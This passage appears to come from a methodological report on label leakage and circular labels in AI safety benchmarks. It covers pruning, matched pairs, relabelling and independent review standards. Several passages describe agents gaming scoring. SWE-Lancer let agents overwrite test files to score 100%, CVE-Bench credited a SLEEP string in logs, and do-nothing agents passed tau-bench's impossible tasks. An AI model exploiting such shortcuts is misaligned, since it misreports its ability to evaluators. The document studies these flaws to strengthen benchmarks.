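After weighting, the effective sample size is about 156 for the 600 safe photographs and 487 for the unsafe ones. A wrong label on one of the 42 large safe photographs would also affect the weighted result 13 times as much as a wrong label on one of the other safe photographs.

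Reweighting is enough when the builder knows the flag and has a reasonable number of items for every combination of flag and label. The AgentDojo steps don't meet this condition because every unsafe step has the INFORMATION tags, which leaves no untagged unsafe steps to give more weight. When a builder balances several flags at once, other combinations soon have no items either.

### Pruning TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476

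Pruning deletes the items that contribute most to the leak. Namjoo and colleagues developed a procedure called Audit-Prune for benchmarks that pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and applied it to TruthfulQA, where six features of the wording predict which answer is true. It works as follows:

1. Fit a logistic regression on the six features and measure its AUROC on held-out pairs.
2. If the AUROC is above a target, here 0.53, score each pair by how much it supports the shortcut.
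3. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the regression and repeat.
4. Once the AUROC reaches the target, go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing it above the target.

The score in the second step is a sum over the features. Each feature adds the size of its regression weight times the gap between the two answers in standard deviations, but only if the gap has the same direction as in the dataset overall. Suppose true answers tend to be longer and contain more negations, with weights of 0.2 for length and 0.8 for negation. If the true answer in a pair has more negations than the false one by two standard deviations but is shorter, the pair scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Length adds nothing because a system that preferred long answers would get this pair wrong.

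On TruthfulQA, the procedure removed 403 of the 790 pairs and then restored 89, leaving 476. The AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and the accuracy of the six features fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. Refitting after each removal made a large difference, since the AUROC never fell below 0.583 when Namjoo and colleagues scored all the pairs once and removed them in that order.

They also compared Audit-Prune with AFLite, an older method that removes the items that a group of classifiers predicts most reliably from a language model's numerical representation of the text. With 476 pairs left, the six features still reached an AUROC of 0.603 after AFLite and 0.715 after random removal. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because only Audit-Prune targeted those six features.

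The losses were uneven across topics. Only 6 of 22 pairs about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics remained, compared with 78 of 100 in the general category of misconceptions. The rankings of 14 open models on the pruned and full sets had a Spearman correlation of 0.915. For random sets of 476 pairs, the correlation with the full-set ranking averaged 0.961, and 8% of those sets fell below 0.915. Pruning therefore changed the ranking only slightly more than removing pairs at random would have.

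### Training on the test set to find the leak

Brown and colleagues recommend that designers train a model on a benchmark's test items before releasing it, although this is normally a form of cheating, to find out what a model could learn from the items without the content they are supposed to test. As a partial-input baseline, they fine-tune the language model Qwen2-7B on the questions and answer options, without any images or video, and score its predictions out of fold.

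Comparing this score with the same model's score before fine-tuning separates patterns in the test set from what the model already knew. On VSI-Bench, fine-tuning raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. The patterns behind such gains can be simple, such as "2" being the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench. On MMMU, a benchmark that requires specialist knowledge, fine-tuning changed the score by only −0.7, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the image. Most of that success must come from knowledge, so rebalancing the answers would do little to reduce it.

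The designer can use each question's score to decide which questions to examine, then rewrite them, vary the answers to similar questions, or accept the bias. Brown and colleagues pruned VSI-Bench with hand-written filters for each type of question, removing 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The fine-tuned video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same share of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the widening came from which questions they removed. An automatic version that removed the same number of questions widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7.

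A language model's score doesn't show which cue the model used, so Brown and colleagues also fit a simpler model on hand-written features. The two models selected largely different questions for removal.

That disagreement supports the general objection that pruning to defeat one kind of predictor may leave cues for another. After AFLite pruned TruthfulQA, for example, six simple features still revealed a leak. Pruning can also create new cues. If a builder deletes most of the counting questions whose answer is "2", the most common remaining answer becomes the best guess. Brown and colleagues did not rerun their diagnostic on the pruned VSI-Bench, and they advise doing so before releasing any refined version.

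Pruning also deletes valid items. Many TruthfulQA questions whose correct answer is "nothing happens" are fair, and deleting them makes the benchmark a worse sample of common misconceptions. Pruning suits a benchmark with many items and a flag unrelated to the construct. The builder should check the pruned benchmark with a predictor not used in the pruning, and publish the list of removed items so that others can score both versions.

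### The corrected MSSBench chat split

MSSBench chat already comes in pairs, each with one request and two photographs. Barrios and Barrios tried to repair it by keeping only the pairs whose photographs have similar files. They first required the longest sides to be within 20% of each other, which reduced 600 pairs to 142. They then dropped the pairs in which their metadata classifier, which uses only seven properties of each file, scored the unsafe photograph higher by more than a small margin. This left 88 pairs.

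| Set | Pairs | Size rule | AUROC of the original metadata classifier | AUROC when refitted on the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MSSBench chat | 600 | 82.3% | 0.879 | – |
| Similar size | 142 | – | – | 0.675 |
| Corrected split | 88 | 50.0% | 0.427 | 0.597 |

Barrios and Barrios dropped the pairs that the classifier got clearly right and kept those it got wrong, however badly, so its AUROC of 0.427 was bound to be poor. The score therefore does not prove that the files no longer reveal the label. A score below 0.5 would not rule out a leak anyway, because reversing all of the classifier's answers would give an AUROC of 0.573.

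A more informative test is whether a new classifier can learn to predict the labels from the 88 pairs. The original classifier had learned patterns from the full set, and the selection removed the pairs where those patterns worked. Other patterns that a system could exploit might remain. When Barrios and Barrios refitted the classifier inside the split and scored it on held-out groups, it reached 0.597, with a 95% interval of 0.383 to 0.686, which includes 0.5. But when they randomly swapped the labels within pairs, only about 4% of the swaps gave a result as extreme (p = 0.043). They had predicted that this test would find nothing, and they conclude that a weak signal remains. 88 pairs are too few to show whether that signal is negligible or fairly large.

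They also fitted four predictors on the decoded pixels, using the picture's shape, simple statistics such as sharpness and brightness, or tiny thumbnails. These scored between 0.508 and 0.580 on the split, and every interval included 0.5. None of the four would detect a difference in photographic style between the two sources, so a model with good vision might still be able to use style as a cue.

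The corrected split rules out image size as an explanation for a good score. All seven commercial models score significantly above the size rule's 50%, from 66.5% for GPT-6 Luna to 92.0% for Claude Opus 5.5.

It is much less useful for ranking models. The 14 open models' rankings on the split and the full set have a Spearman correlation of 0.71. Qwen3.5-0.8B rises from 13th to 5th, while Qwen3.5-9B falls from 4th to 9th. The rise fits the letterboxing experiment, in which Qwen3.5-0.8B improved once all images had the same dimensions. But some of the reshuffling may be due to chance, since cutting 600 pairs to 88 makes the margin of error about 2.6 times as wide. Ranking the models on many random sets of 88 pairs, as Namjoo and colleagues did with random subsets of TruthfulQA, would show how much reshuffling to expect from the smaller size alone.

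Small differences between commercial models are also uncertain. Qwen3.8-Flash moves from fifth to second of the seven, but it leads DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by only 4.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 11.4, and Muse Spark 1.3 by 2.3 points. Among the five models with intervals, the smallest difference whose interval excludes zero is 8.5 points. A builder could use the split to check whether size explains a model's score, but would need many more matched pairs to tell which of two similar models is safer.

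### Why matched pairs cancel only some shortcuts

Matching removes the influence of whatever the two items in a pair share. To see why it leaves other cues, write a system's risk score as three parts:

risk score = a(request) + b(image) + c(request, image)

Here a depends only on the request, b only on the image, and c on the combination. In MSSBench chat, both items in a pair have the same request, so a is equal for both and can't distinguish them. But b still can, which is how image size predicts the label. HoliSafe instead pairs two requests with one image, which cancels b but leaves a, and the request alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.914.

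A stricter design pairs each of two requests with each of two images, so that every request and every image appears once with each label. The example below is invented.

| Constructed example | Deep pool | Shallow pool |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I dive in here?" | Safe | Unsafe |
| "Can my friend, who can't swim, stand here?" | Unsafe | Safe |

Adding a score for the request to a score for the image can't separate the safe cells from the unsafe ones. Only c can separate them, so a system has to evaluate the request and the image together.

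Even this design leaves shortcuts that depend on the combination of image and request. Barrios and Barrios cite Naser and Al-Azani for the point that pairing cancels only additive shortcuts, the ones in a and b. If the builder found the images for safe combinations by searching for the request's words, a system could rely on how well the image matches the request without assessing the danger. Pairing can't cancel c, because c also contains the judgement that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

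### Rebuilding items from one source

Rebuilding the benchmark addresses the cause of the leak. For MSSBench chat, the builder would take both photographs in each pair from the same collection and save them the same way. In one subset of LinuxArena, people wrote the attacks and a model generated the honest runs, so a rebuild would have the same kind of author produce both. Unlike pruning and matching, rebuilding can remove cues that nobody has measured, such as photographic style.

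Writing new items also takes more work, because each one needs a label. Namjoo and colleagues give this as a reason to prune instead, since rewritten answers must be checked for truth, while pruning keeps pairs that people have already verified. Scores on the new items are not comparable with scores on the old ones, so earlier models need to be retested.

Using a single source for all items does not always prevent leaks. One set of templates generated most question types in VSI-Bench, but the questions still leak because their answers are unevenly distributed. In questions about object size, the type of object largely predicts the answer because some objects, such as dishwashers, barely vary in size. Brown and colleagues suggest dropping such objects or collecting more varied examples. The builder therefore has to balance the answers as well as the sources, and rerun the baseline on the finished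 items. Barrios and Barrios also advise publishing each pair's identifier and each image's source and resolution, which would let others find a leak of this kind in minutes.

### Adding counterexamples for flags that carry risk information

Some flags, such as the INFORMATION tags in AgentDojo, should stay in the benchmark because a good system would use them. The fault is that the data has no unsafe steps without these tags, which appear in all 352 unsafe steps and 37% of the safe ones.

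Adding unsafe steps without tags would test whether a guard can recognise danger when the tag is missing. A builder could add 200 of them, for example by planting instructions in ordinary sentences. A rule that blocks every tagged step would then catch 352 of 552 unsafe steps, and its balanced accuracy would fall from 81.5% to 63.4%.

With about 600 such steps, the tags would no longer predict the label at all. That would probably go too far, because it would penalize guards for using a real sign of risk. The builder doesn't need to find the perfect proportion if they report results separately for each combination of tag and label. A guard that depends on the tags will do badly on untagged unsafe steps and tagged safe ones, however many there are.

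Namjoo and colleagues made counterexamples for TruthfulQA. They asked a language model to write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the wording typical of true answers, such as an opening "no", and the true answer is a plain statement. A second model and then a person checked which answer was true. A classifier trained on TruthfulQA using only the six features got all 131 pairs wrong.

They then trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using either the full TruthfulQA or the pruned version. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in 26.7% of the counterexamples after training on the full set and in 45.0% after training on the pruned set. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly. Training on random sets of 476 pairs gave no such general improvement, so the pruned set's smaller size doesn't explain the gains. On another 131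 pairs with naturally worded answers, none of the nine changed significantly.

These results show that the leak can mislead a classifier trained on the benchmark and that pruning reduces the harm, but not that chat models tested on TruthfulQA use the same cue. The counterexamples are deliberately unnatural, so accuracy on them should appear alongside accuracy on ordinary items, not replace it.

### Relabelling without the flags

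Relabelling takes the most work of any repair, but it is the only one that can fix a circular label. The new labellers should not see the flags, the original labels or any system's output. At one minute per judgement, two people would each need 20 hours to label the 1,200 cases of MSSBench chat, plus time to settle disagreements. A builder can start with a random sample. If 20 of 200 relabelled items had wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 10%, give or take about 4 points.

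To hide the flags, the builder should show photographs in frames of the same size and remove the subset name from an agent's record. Labellers still need to know that a passage came from an outside email, so a neutral note about its origin can replace the tags. The builder also has to decide how much context to show. In AgentHarm-Traj, identical tool calls carry different labels because they serve different tasks. Labellers who see only the call will judge the action, while those who see the whole task will also judge its purpose.

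Each person labels independently, following written criteria. The builder then measures agreement, often with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people agree on 180 of 200 items, or 90%. If each calls half the items unsafe, they would agree on 50% by chance, and κ is 0.80. If each calls only 10% unsafe, they would agree on 82% by chance, and κ is 0.44. A report should therefore give the raw agreement and the share of unsafe labels along with κ.

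A third person settles the disagreements, ideally after reading both sets of reasons without knowing who wrote them or what the original label was. Some items will stay disputed because the photograph or record doesn't contain enough information. Marking these as ambiguous and scoring them separately is better than forcing a label on them. Publishing the individual judgements lets others see which labels were close.

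High agreement between annotators shows that they applied the criteria in the same way, but the criteria may still fail to identify what is dangerous. Two annotators who call every "delete" command unsafe will agree perfectly on those commands, and their labels will follow the tool name as closely as a program's would. Running the partial-input baseline on the new labels can reveal this pattern. If the flag still predicts the labels, either it carries real information about risk or the annotators could see it and relied on it.

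Agreement on one question is also weak evidence about another. Barrios and Barrios had two people judge 100 model answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the two judges agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer warned of a risk (κ = 0.98). MSSBench's own labels seem less reliable. One person judged 20 situations that the benchmark classes as offensive and labels unsafe, without seeing the labels, and saw danger in only four. Twenty items and one judge are too few to estimate an error rate, but that category supplies 134 of the 600 chat pairs, so relabelling could sensibly start there.

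## How independent reviewers judge a safety benchmark

A builder who repairs a benchmark by relabelling it or removing items from it also decides when the repair is good enough, so people who rely on the score need a judgement from somebody else. That judgement has to address a specific claim, because the same score can be sound evidence for one claim and no evidence for another. For the largest published reviews, reviewers read hundreds of papers briefly. These reviews show which weaknesses are common but can rarely establish whether a particular benchmark's labels are circular.

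### What two large reviews found

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out all but 522. Its screening decisions had an F1 of 84% against human decisions on 50 articles. A team of 29 experts then kept 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each, one expert answered a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

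Two experts reviewed each of 46 randomly chosen papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a statistic that is similar to Cohen's κ but assumes that guesses are spread evenly over the possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, that score would mean they gave the same answer for about 76% of papers. The questions were mostly about what the authors had written and done. Experts would probably agree less about whether a benchmark's labels are valid.

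Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of the phenomenon they were meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. About 37% of all the benchmarks therefore have a contested definition, and another 22% have none. Alignment benchmarks often have contested definitions because they target qualities such as harmlessness. A contested definition makes a circular label harder to challenge, since the builder can reply that the labelling rule is simply what "harmful" means, but it doesn't make the label circular.

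Of the new benchmarks, 42.6% reuse data from earlier ones, so old leaks can spread, as they did from HaluEval to HaluBench. (The paper's recommendations give 38.2% for reuse, but its results report that figure for human exams and other existing sources.) Only 16.0% of the new benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence of construct validity was offered for 53.4%, but this includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

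From these findings, Bean and colleagues derived eight recommendations, each with a short checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only the phenomenon, controlling for unrelated demands such as a strict answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Report the strengths and weaknesses of any reused dataset, and compare scores on the old and new versions.
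5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some items private.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the models' errors, and check whether something outside the phenomenon explains them.
8. Justify each step from the definition to the task, the metric and the claim.

The checklist has no item on whether the builder computed the labels from features that the tested system can also use. A careful reviewer might notice this problem by following the advice to measure only the phenomenon. Error analysis can miss it, because it starts from answers that the benchmark counts as wrong, and a guard that copies the labelling rule never gives such answers.

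Bean and colleagues also apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but ask for more clarity where people interpret the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Readers can use a verdict like this to decide which claims to accept, which they could not do with a total score for the benchmark's quality.

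Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 79 (38%) ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. For 166 (79%), the main or only metric is a share of binary outcomes, such as harmful or harmless. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

These figures don't measure circularity. A builder can take the definition of harm from a law and still label the items with a keyword rule, and a pass-or-fail label can be correct. But circular labels are harder to notice when a benchmark has no outside definition of harm, because a reviewer can then check the labels only against the rule. Binary labels also make circularity harder to notice, because they hide information that graded labels might reveal, as the five-level risk ratings in AgentTrust did.

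Yu and colleagues examine one benchmark, AIR 2024, in more detail. Its builders took their risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and the language model that scores the answers agrees closely with people (κ = 0.86). Yu and colleagues praise this grounding, but criticise the builders for reporting an 89% refusal rate without a confidence interval and for testing only single messages. Because a language model generated most of the prompts, they also recommend adding more from real use.

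These criticisms would help someone decide how far to generalise from the refusal rate. But none of the review's ten recommendations is to try predicting the labels from irrelevant features, so a benchmark could satisfy all ten and still have the leak that Barrios and Barrios found in MSSBench chat.

### Standards that a reviewer can apply

The most direct question about circular labels comes from QUADAS, a tool that Whiting and colleagues published in 2003 for judging the quality of studies of medical diagnostic tests. Reviewers using it check whether the reference standard was independent of the test, meaning that the test did not form part of it. If it was not independent, the study has incorporation bias. Reviewers also check whether the people who interpreted the reference standard knew the test's result.

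Both questions apply easily to benchmarks. A reviewer can ask whether the tested systems, or the features they use, helped to produce the labels, and whether the labellers could see those systems' answers. QUADAS also allows the answer "unclear", so a reviewer doesn't have to guess "yes" or "no" when a paper barely describes its labelling.

Standards for AI benchmarks do not always include this rule, even when the researchers who write them know it. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) cites a bioinformatics guide that advises against using the methods under evaluation to create the gold standard, but none of the 14 design criteria among its 46 criteria repeats this advice. They do include reporting how well random answers would score and explaining how the task follows from the concept being tested.

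Reuel and colleagues used the criteria to score 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, scored lowest, at 5.5, while GPQA, a graduate-level science test, scored 11.0. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy way to reproduce the original results. The scores measure how well people can use and interpret a benchmark. Reuel and colleagues state that construct validity is outside their scope because judging it would require deep analysis by experts in each field.

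The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is more relevant to the problem because it covers how a program decides that an agent has succeeded. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, developed it from 17 benchmarks and applied it to ten. Its checks include whether the agent is isolated from the correct answers, whether anyone verified those answers, and how a trivial agent would score.

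Such questions can expose serious faults. In the airline part of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes all of these tasks, even if it can't apply the airline's rules. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, let agents overwrite the files that tested their work, so an agent could score 100% without completing any jobs.

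Zhu and colleagues also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites, and found a label that followed a structural flag. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right. CVE-Bench counted the attack as successful if the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log. Agents could therefore pass by placing SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%. A reviewer could have found it by reading the scoring code, but not by reading only the description of the attack.

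*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for scientific studies that use machine learning, has eight modules, including one on leakage and one on metrics and uncertainty. An earlier proposal, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), is more demanding. It requires researchers to fill in a template, called a model info sheet, with precise arguments that each type of leakage is absent. To argue that images do not leak their labels, for example, a benchmark's builder has to explain why image size and source are harmless, which the builder could overlook when just ticking a box that says "we checked for leakage".

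The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014, apply the ideas of Cronbach, Meehl and Messick to practical testing. They require a separate argument, supported by evidence, for each intended interpretation of a score, so the claim that a guard reproduces the reference labels and the claim that it recognises danger each need their own evidence.

Most of these standards bind nobody:

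| Standard | Issued by | Whom it binds | Most relevant item for a circular label |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUADAS | Medical researchers | Nobody directly | Whether the test formed part of the reference standard |
| Checklist by Bean and colleagues | Academic researchers | Nobody | Whether failures correlate with something outside the phenomenon |
| BetterBench | Researchers, mostly at Stanford | Nobody | How the builders constructed the benchmark |
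| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Researchers at universities, companies and the UK AI Safety Institute | Nobody | Whether the correct answers are verified, and how a trivial agent scores |
| *REFORMS* | Researchers from several disciplines | Nobody directly | The module on leakage |
| *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* | Three US professional associations | Nobody by law | Evidence for each intended interpretation |
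| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Companies that sign it | Internal validity of evaluations |

The EU Code has the most official weight. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Circular labels undermine internal validity, because the score would be high whether or not the model had the property being tested. They don't affect reproducibility, because a circular result will come out the same every time.

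In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a first public draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, an interview study of benchmark developers, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) see the draft as a sign of growing momentum and suggest that bodies like NIST could collect feedback on how people use benchmarks.

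Conferences have more immediate power because they can reject a paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a separate track for datasets and evaluations. But rejection doesn't stop anyone from using a benchmark, and some builders never submit theirs for review. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and reports that 36% exist only as preprints. It lists 46 such benchmarks, which is 24% of the total, so the 36% figure presumably excludes benchmarks with no known place of publication. AdvBench, one of the preprints, has more than 2,600 citations.

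### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer who can read only the paper depends on its authors to disclose the problem. Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks using papers, websites and code published by the benchmarks' developers, and excluded information from third parties. This kept their scoring consistent, but the method can't reveal an unpublished labelling rule.

To check for circular labels, a reviewer needs the items, the labelling code, and each tested system's answer to each item. If a model wrote the labels, the reviewer also needs its exact version and instructions. Yu and colleagues recommend recording these details word for word, because small changes to a prompt can change safety judgements. Builders sometimes have good reason to keep items private, since published items could end up in the training data of future models. A confidentiality agreement can protect the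 items without restricting what the reviewer publishes about them.

An independent reviewer must also have nothing to gain from the result. This rules out the benchmark's builder and any company whose model ranks well on the benchmark. Someone who built a competing benchmark has the opposite incentive, which is an equal problem. A language model can't be the independent reviewer if it helped to label the items or appears in the results, because its mistakes may be the ones under investigation.

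Reviewers with a stake in a benchmark can still find serious faults in it. Two of the researchers who developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist had also helped to build CVE-Bench, and their review found that CVE-Bench greatly overstated what agents could do. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that the resulting changes improved the benchmark. Readers can trust the faults that such reviewers report, because the reviewers had no reason to invent them, but have less reason to trust a report that everything else is sound.

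Finally, the reviewer must be free to publish a negative finding. Suppose independent reviewers examine ten benchmarks and reject four, but each builder can veto publication. Readers may then see only six favourable reviews and conclude that benchmarks are generally sound, even though every reviewer was honest. It is fairer to give the builder a fixed period to correct factual errors and write a reply, and then publish the review and the reply together. BetterBench has a public website where developers can dispute a score after publication.

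Using two reviewers guards against individual error only if they judge separately before they talk. In BetterBench, at least two authors reviewed each benchmark and then had to agree on a final score. They never needed a third person to settle a dispute, but this is hard to interpret because one reviewer may have persuaded the other or given way. Publishing the scores from before the discussion would show how much the result depends on the reviewer.

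### A model review of the 1,000-call benchmark

The review below applies these principles to the constructed benchmark, which labels a call unsafe if it has at least two of three flags. The numbers in the review are invented but consistent with the earlier example. The builder claims the benchmark measures how well a guard recognises dangerous tool calls, and reports scores of 100% for one guard and 74% for another.

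The reviewer asks for the 1,000 calls with their flags and labels, the labelling code, the exact input each guard received, and each guard's answers. The builder supplies all of these and agrees in writing that the reviewer may publish any finding.

**Labelling code.** The reviewer runs the code and reproduces all 1,000 labels from the three flags. No person judged any call.

A logistic regression on the three flags predicts every label correctly on held-out calls. This adds little to what the reviewer learned by reading the rule, but it would have revealed the problem if the builder had withheld the code. Holding out whole domains would not have revealed it, because the builder applied the same rule everywhere and a predictor that has learned the rule does equally well on new tools and domains.

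**Blind relabelling.** Two people label a random sample of 200 calls without seeing the flags as a list, the original labels or the guards' answers, and a third settles their disagreements. They reject 38 of the original labels, or 19%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 24%. The reviewer chose a random sample because calls on which a guard disagrees with the benchmark are mislabelled more often, so checking only those would overstate the error rate.

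With about 19% of the labels wrong, the guard with the perfect score must be repeating the benchmark's mistakes.

When the guards are rescored on the 200 new labels, the one that scored 100% gets 162 calls right (81.0%), and the one that scored 74% gets 181 right (90.5%). Only the second guard is right on 34 of the calls, and only the first is right on 15. The second guard leads by 9.5 points (95% interval about 3 to 16), so the published ranking is probably backwards.

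| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The published score shows how well a guard recognises dangerous calls | Unsupported claim | A rule produced every label, and people reject about a fifth of them |
| The published score shows how closely a guard follows the two-flag rule | Narrower claim supported | The labels are correct by definition for this purpose |
| On calls like these, the guard that scored 74% judges danger more accurately than the one that scored 100% | Claim supported | Blind labels on a random sample favour it, and the interval excludes zero |

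A claim judged "unsupported" may still be true. A guard that scored well on the original labels might also recognise danger, but the score is not good evidence that it does. If the builder had refused to supply the items, reviewers would also have judged the published claim "unsupported", without finding that the labels were wrong.

The narrower claim is still useful. If a company's policy uses exactly this rule, the company could use the benchmark to check that its guard enforces the policy. It would have to describe the result as compliance with the policy rather than as safety.

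The verdict also applies only to the version of the benchmark reviewed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends a new audit whenever builders change the tasks, the scoring program or the surrounding software. It examined AutoLab, a benchmark in which 24 tasks had a shortcut that could earn credit without the intended ability, though several agents completed such tasks properly.

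According to the paper, a benchmark can't rely on current agents ignoring an available shortcut. The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 calls. Even if no existing guard copied the rule behind the labels, the first one that did would score well.

### Objections about self-reporting and upkeep

Benchmark builders often fill in checklists themselves. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to its own benchmark, AGENT4SCI. It describes how the authors kept the tested agent away from the held-out data and had a separate agent compute the scores. It also names the lack of a comparison between the agents and human researchers as the main gap. This disclosure is useful, but the authors also decided what counted as satisfying each item.

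Even outside assessors can reward documentation. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench a point for discussing the effects of its unavoidable flaws, even though they noted that the discussion was insufficient. They gave SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, a point for verified test cases, but their recorded reason was that the paper mentions no verification process. BetterBench weights all criteria equally, so naming a contact person counts as much as defining what the benchmark tests.

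Reuel and colleagues accept that developers could exploit this by choosing the easiest criteria, but reply that even a benchmark improved in this way is better than one that meets no criteria. That is convincing for faults such as missing instructions or broken code, where each small repair helps somebody, but not for circular labels. The builder of the 1,000-call benchmark could document the rule fully, add a licence and answer every email, and about 200 labels would still be wrong.

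A better response is to make the checklist items harder to satisfy with written assurances. A checklist can require the score, features and code of the best partial-input baseline, rather than a statement that the builder considered leakage. Outsiders can then rerun the baseline and compare scores. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist already has an item of this kind, which requires results from trivial agents. SWE-Lancer, SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench, BIRD, Cybench and MLE-bench all failed that item, although they all earned the points for public code and a public scoring program.

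Describing the labelling process may not be enough. BIRD, a benchmark in which models write database queries, relied on agreement between two annotators. Zhu and colleagues marked it down on the checklist because nobody checked for cases where both annotators had made the same mistake.

Developers also have limited time, and little reason to spend it on a benchmark after publication. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. All five knew that benchmarks lose validity over time, for example when models train on the items or new kinds of harmful content appear. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had never updated theirs and had no plans to.

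Their reasons were mostly practical. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anyone used it. Another, who worked on mental health, needed new data that were hard to obtain. His original labels had already required training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation, and he noted that clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm. The participants in industry based their safety decisions on internal tests, user logs and feedback, which companies rarely let outsiders examine, rather than on published benchmarks.

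Five interviews can show that these obstacles exist but not how common they are. The participants came mainly from the researchers' own professional networks and social media, and they may have described their work too favourably. Solanke's catalogue offers broader but cruder evidence of neglect, listing 137 of the 195 benchmarks as having stale code repositories and 96 as having stale datasets. A stale repository is a weak sign of invalidity, though, because sound items and labels may need no changes.

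The effort of upkeep is more of an objection to repeated reviews than to a first check for circular labels. Reading the labelling code and fitting a simple predictor take little time once the reviewer has the files, and relabelling a sample of 200 ordinary items takes each person only a few hours. Labels that need clinical experts cost far more, so a reviewer may have to accept a smaller sample and a wider uncertainty interval.

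Some problems develop after a benchmark's release, and a builder who can't promise updates can at least publish an expiry date. The interviewee who maintained his benchmark estimated one for each dataset he released. BetterBench recommends that builders who stop maintaining a benchmark announce that they have retired it. Li and colleagues call for shared standards on when to update or retire benchmarks, so that each developer doesn't have to invent a policy alone.

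People may also disagree about safety for good reasons. Some of the developers Li and colleagues interviewed treated low agreement between annotators as a problem to overcome. Others saw it as real information, since a stereotype that offends people in one country may mean little in another. If there is no single correct label, a reviewer seems to have no basis for calling the existing labels wrong.

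In that case, the reviewer can compare each label with the spread of human judgements. If 18 of 20 people consider a call harmless and the benchmark labels it unsafe, the label needs justification. If they split ten to ten, the evidence doesn't support a firm label in either direction. Bean and colleagues likewise recommend metrics that preserve the variation in subjective labels. A reviewer can still check for circularity without deciding which calls are dangerous, because the check is whether a program computed the labels from three flags.
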